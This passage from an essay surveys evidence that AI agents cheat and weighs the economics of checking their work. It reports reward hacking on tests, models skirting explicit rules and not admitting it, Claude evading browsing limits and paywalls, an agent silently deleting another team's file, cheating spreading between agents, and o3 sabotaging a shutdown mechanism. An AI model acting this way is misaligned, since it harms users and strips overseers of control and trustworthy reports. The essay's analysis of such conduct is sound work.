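Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing what the check was meant to ensure. An AI accountant would be reward hacking if it made the books balance by inventing an expense.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives the figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,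 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The range is encouraging in one respect, because some of the most capable models cheat least, so greater ability doesn't have to mean less obedience. A rate of 0.8% is still a lot for some purposes. An agent that handled 1,000 such tasks a month would cheat on about eight. (A test for cheating has to give the agent some way to cheat, so rates in everyday work may be lower.)

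The ranking also depends on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules, and all five tried to get around the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, they did so in anywhere from 7.8% of runs, for Claude Mythos Preview, to 14.1%, for GPT-5.4. When asked afterward, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. They often described what they had done as allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding.

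AI models also misbehave outside tests of cheating. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

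*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports in which users describe agents misbehaving. Overeagerness is the most common category, appearing in 43% of reports, while 17% involve destructive actions and 6% reward hacking. About 41% of the incidents did no real damage, and 3.4% did severe or irreversible harm. The reports are unverified, an AI sorted them, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident, so they show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often.

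When a firm runs many agents, these failures may spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When an agent saw that a teammate had cheated and got the work accepted, it cheated 94% of the time. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents also carried the habit over to new problems. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, but only 2% of the others did. A firm that replaced 20 clerks with 20 agents might therefore find either almost no cheating or a great deal of it.

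An AI that deletes a file to finish a job is behaving more like a careless contractor than an enemy, and none of this is evidence that AI wants to take over the world. Some laboratory tests come closer to Grace's third step. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on math problems. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 7. The researchers who ran the test attribute the sabotage to training that rewards finishing the task, not to a survival instinct. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but an AI that resists shutdown to finish its work is as hard to shut down as one that resists out of fear. InternetUA also mentions research published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more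 serious kinds of misbehavior.

### When checking costs more than doing

It is hard to tell whether an agent has cheated. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants opportunities to cheat, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, but a firm can't do this with its real accounts.

Catalini and his co-authors build an economic theory on this difficulty. For every task, they compare the cost of having an AI do it with the cost of having a person check the result. Compute and data quickly lower the cost of using the AI, but the cost of checking falls slowly if at all, because people have only so many hours. Comparing the two costs sorts work into four zones. The figures and examples in the table are invented.

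| Zone | Cheap for AI to do? | Affordable to check? | Tasks out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40 | Matching invoices to bank payments |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20 | Advising a client to sell the warehouse |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 10 | Counting the stock |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30 | Winning the trust of a nervous client |

The second zone is the dangerous one because the advice costs almost nothing and reads well, but nobody will know for years whether it was any good. Firms are therefore tempted to use it unchecked. Agents then produce what Catalini and colleagues call counterfeit utility, which is work that scores well on everything that is measured but fails to give people what they wanted. If enough of the economy ran this way, measured output could rise sharply while people got less and less of what they wanted.

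They track the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the table, the gap is 60 − 50, or 10 points, even though 20 tasks are in the risky zone. The gap can understate the problem because it also subtracts the 10 tasks that people can check but AI can't do.

Their formula for the cost of checking is

cost = w × t / S

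where w is the checker's wage, t is how long the result takes to show whether it was right, and S is the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often see where a plan will fail without waiting for it to happen. Say a junior accountant at $40 an hour needs six hours to review a set of books, which costs $240, while a senior one at $160 needs a single hour. The senior is cheaper. If demand for good checkers pushes the senior's pay to $300 an hour, a firm that will spend at most $200 on the review stops doing it. (The formula also treats a wait of five years like five years of work, which seems too strong. Catalini and colleagues justify it by saying that the checker remains liable for the whole period.)

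It would be cheaper to have one AI check another, but both may miss the same errors. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if their mistakes are the same. Vaid's experiments also suggest that other agents may copy a cheat even after a reviewer catches it.

Catalini and his co-authors expect checking AI's work to become some of the most valuable human work, along with deciding what AI should aim for and accepting liability when it fails. But checking could employ far fewer people than the work it replaces. If checking a set of books takes a tenth of the time it took to prepare them, a firm with five accountants would need only half of one accountant's time for the same books. It would have to take on ten times as much work to keep all five employed.

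The supply of people who can check AI's work could also shrink. In the model, education and practice multiply to produce expertise, so schooling doesn't help someone who never does the work. Firms that hand routine tasks to AI stop training the people who would later have checked it. In the American payroll data, firms hire fewer young people into exposed jobs, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The experts who remain speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data. Catalini and colleagues suggest realistic simulations to replace the lost practice, better tools for seeing what agents are doing, and AI that defaults to cautious behavior when nobody can supervise it.

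Catalini and colleagues present all this as an answer to Restrepo, and insist that people will be missed after all. The answer only partly succeeds, because Restrepo assumes AI that can do all work, and checking is work. They themselves say that machines take over a check once it can be reduced to a reliable measurement, as Lean has done for mathematical proofs. But they add a reason for keeping people that has nothing to do with skill. A principal who doubts whether an AI is trustworthy can't settle the doubt by asking a similar AI, however capable. This reason would disappear if people could prove that an AI was aligned, so these checking jobs exist partly because AI can't be fully trusted.

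The theory comes from a working paper that does not estimate how large the four zones are. Its prediction that the gap will widen follows largely from the assumption that checking depends on scarce human time, and better tools could prove that assumption wrong. The argument about incentives is harder to dispute. A firm that skips the check keeps the savings, while its customers or the public may bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their agents cause. Under such rules, an accountant's signature would be worth a good deal to the firm, and the accountant could refuse to give it.
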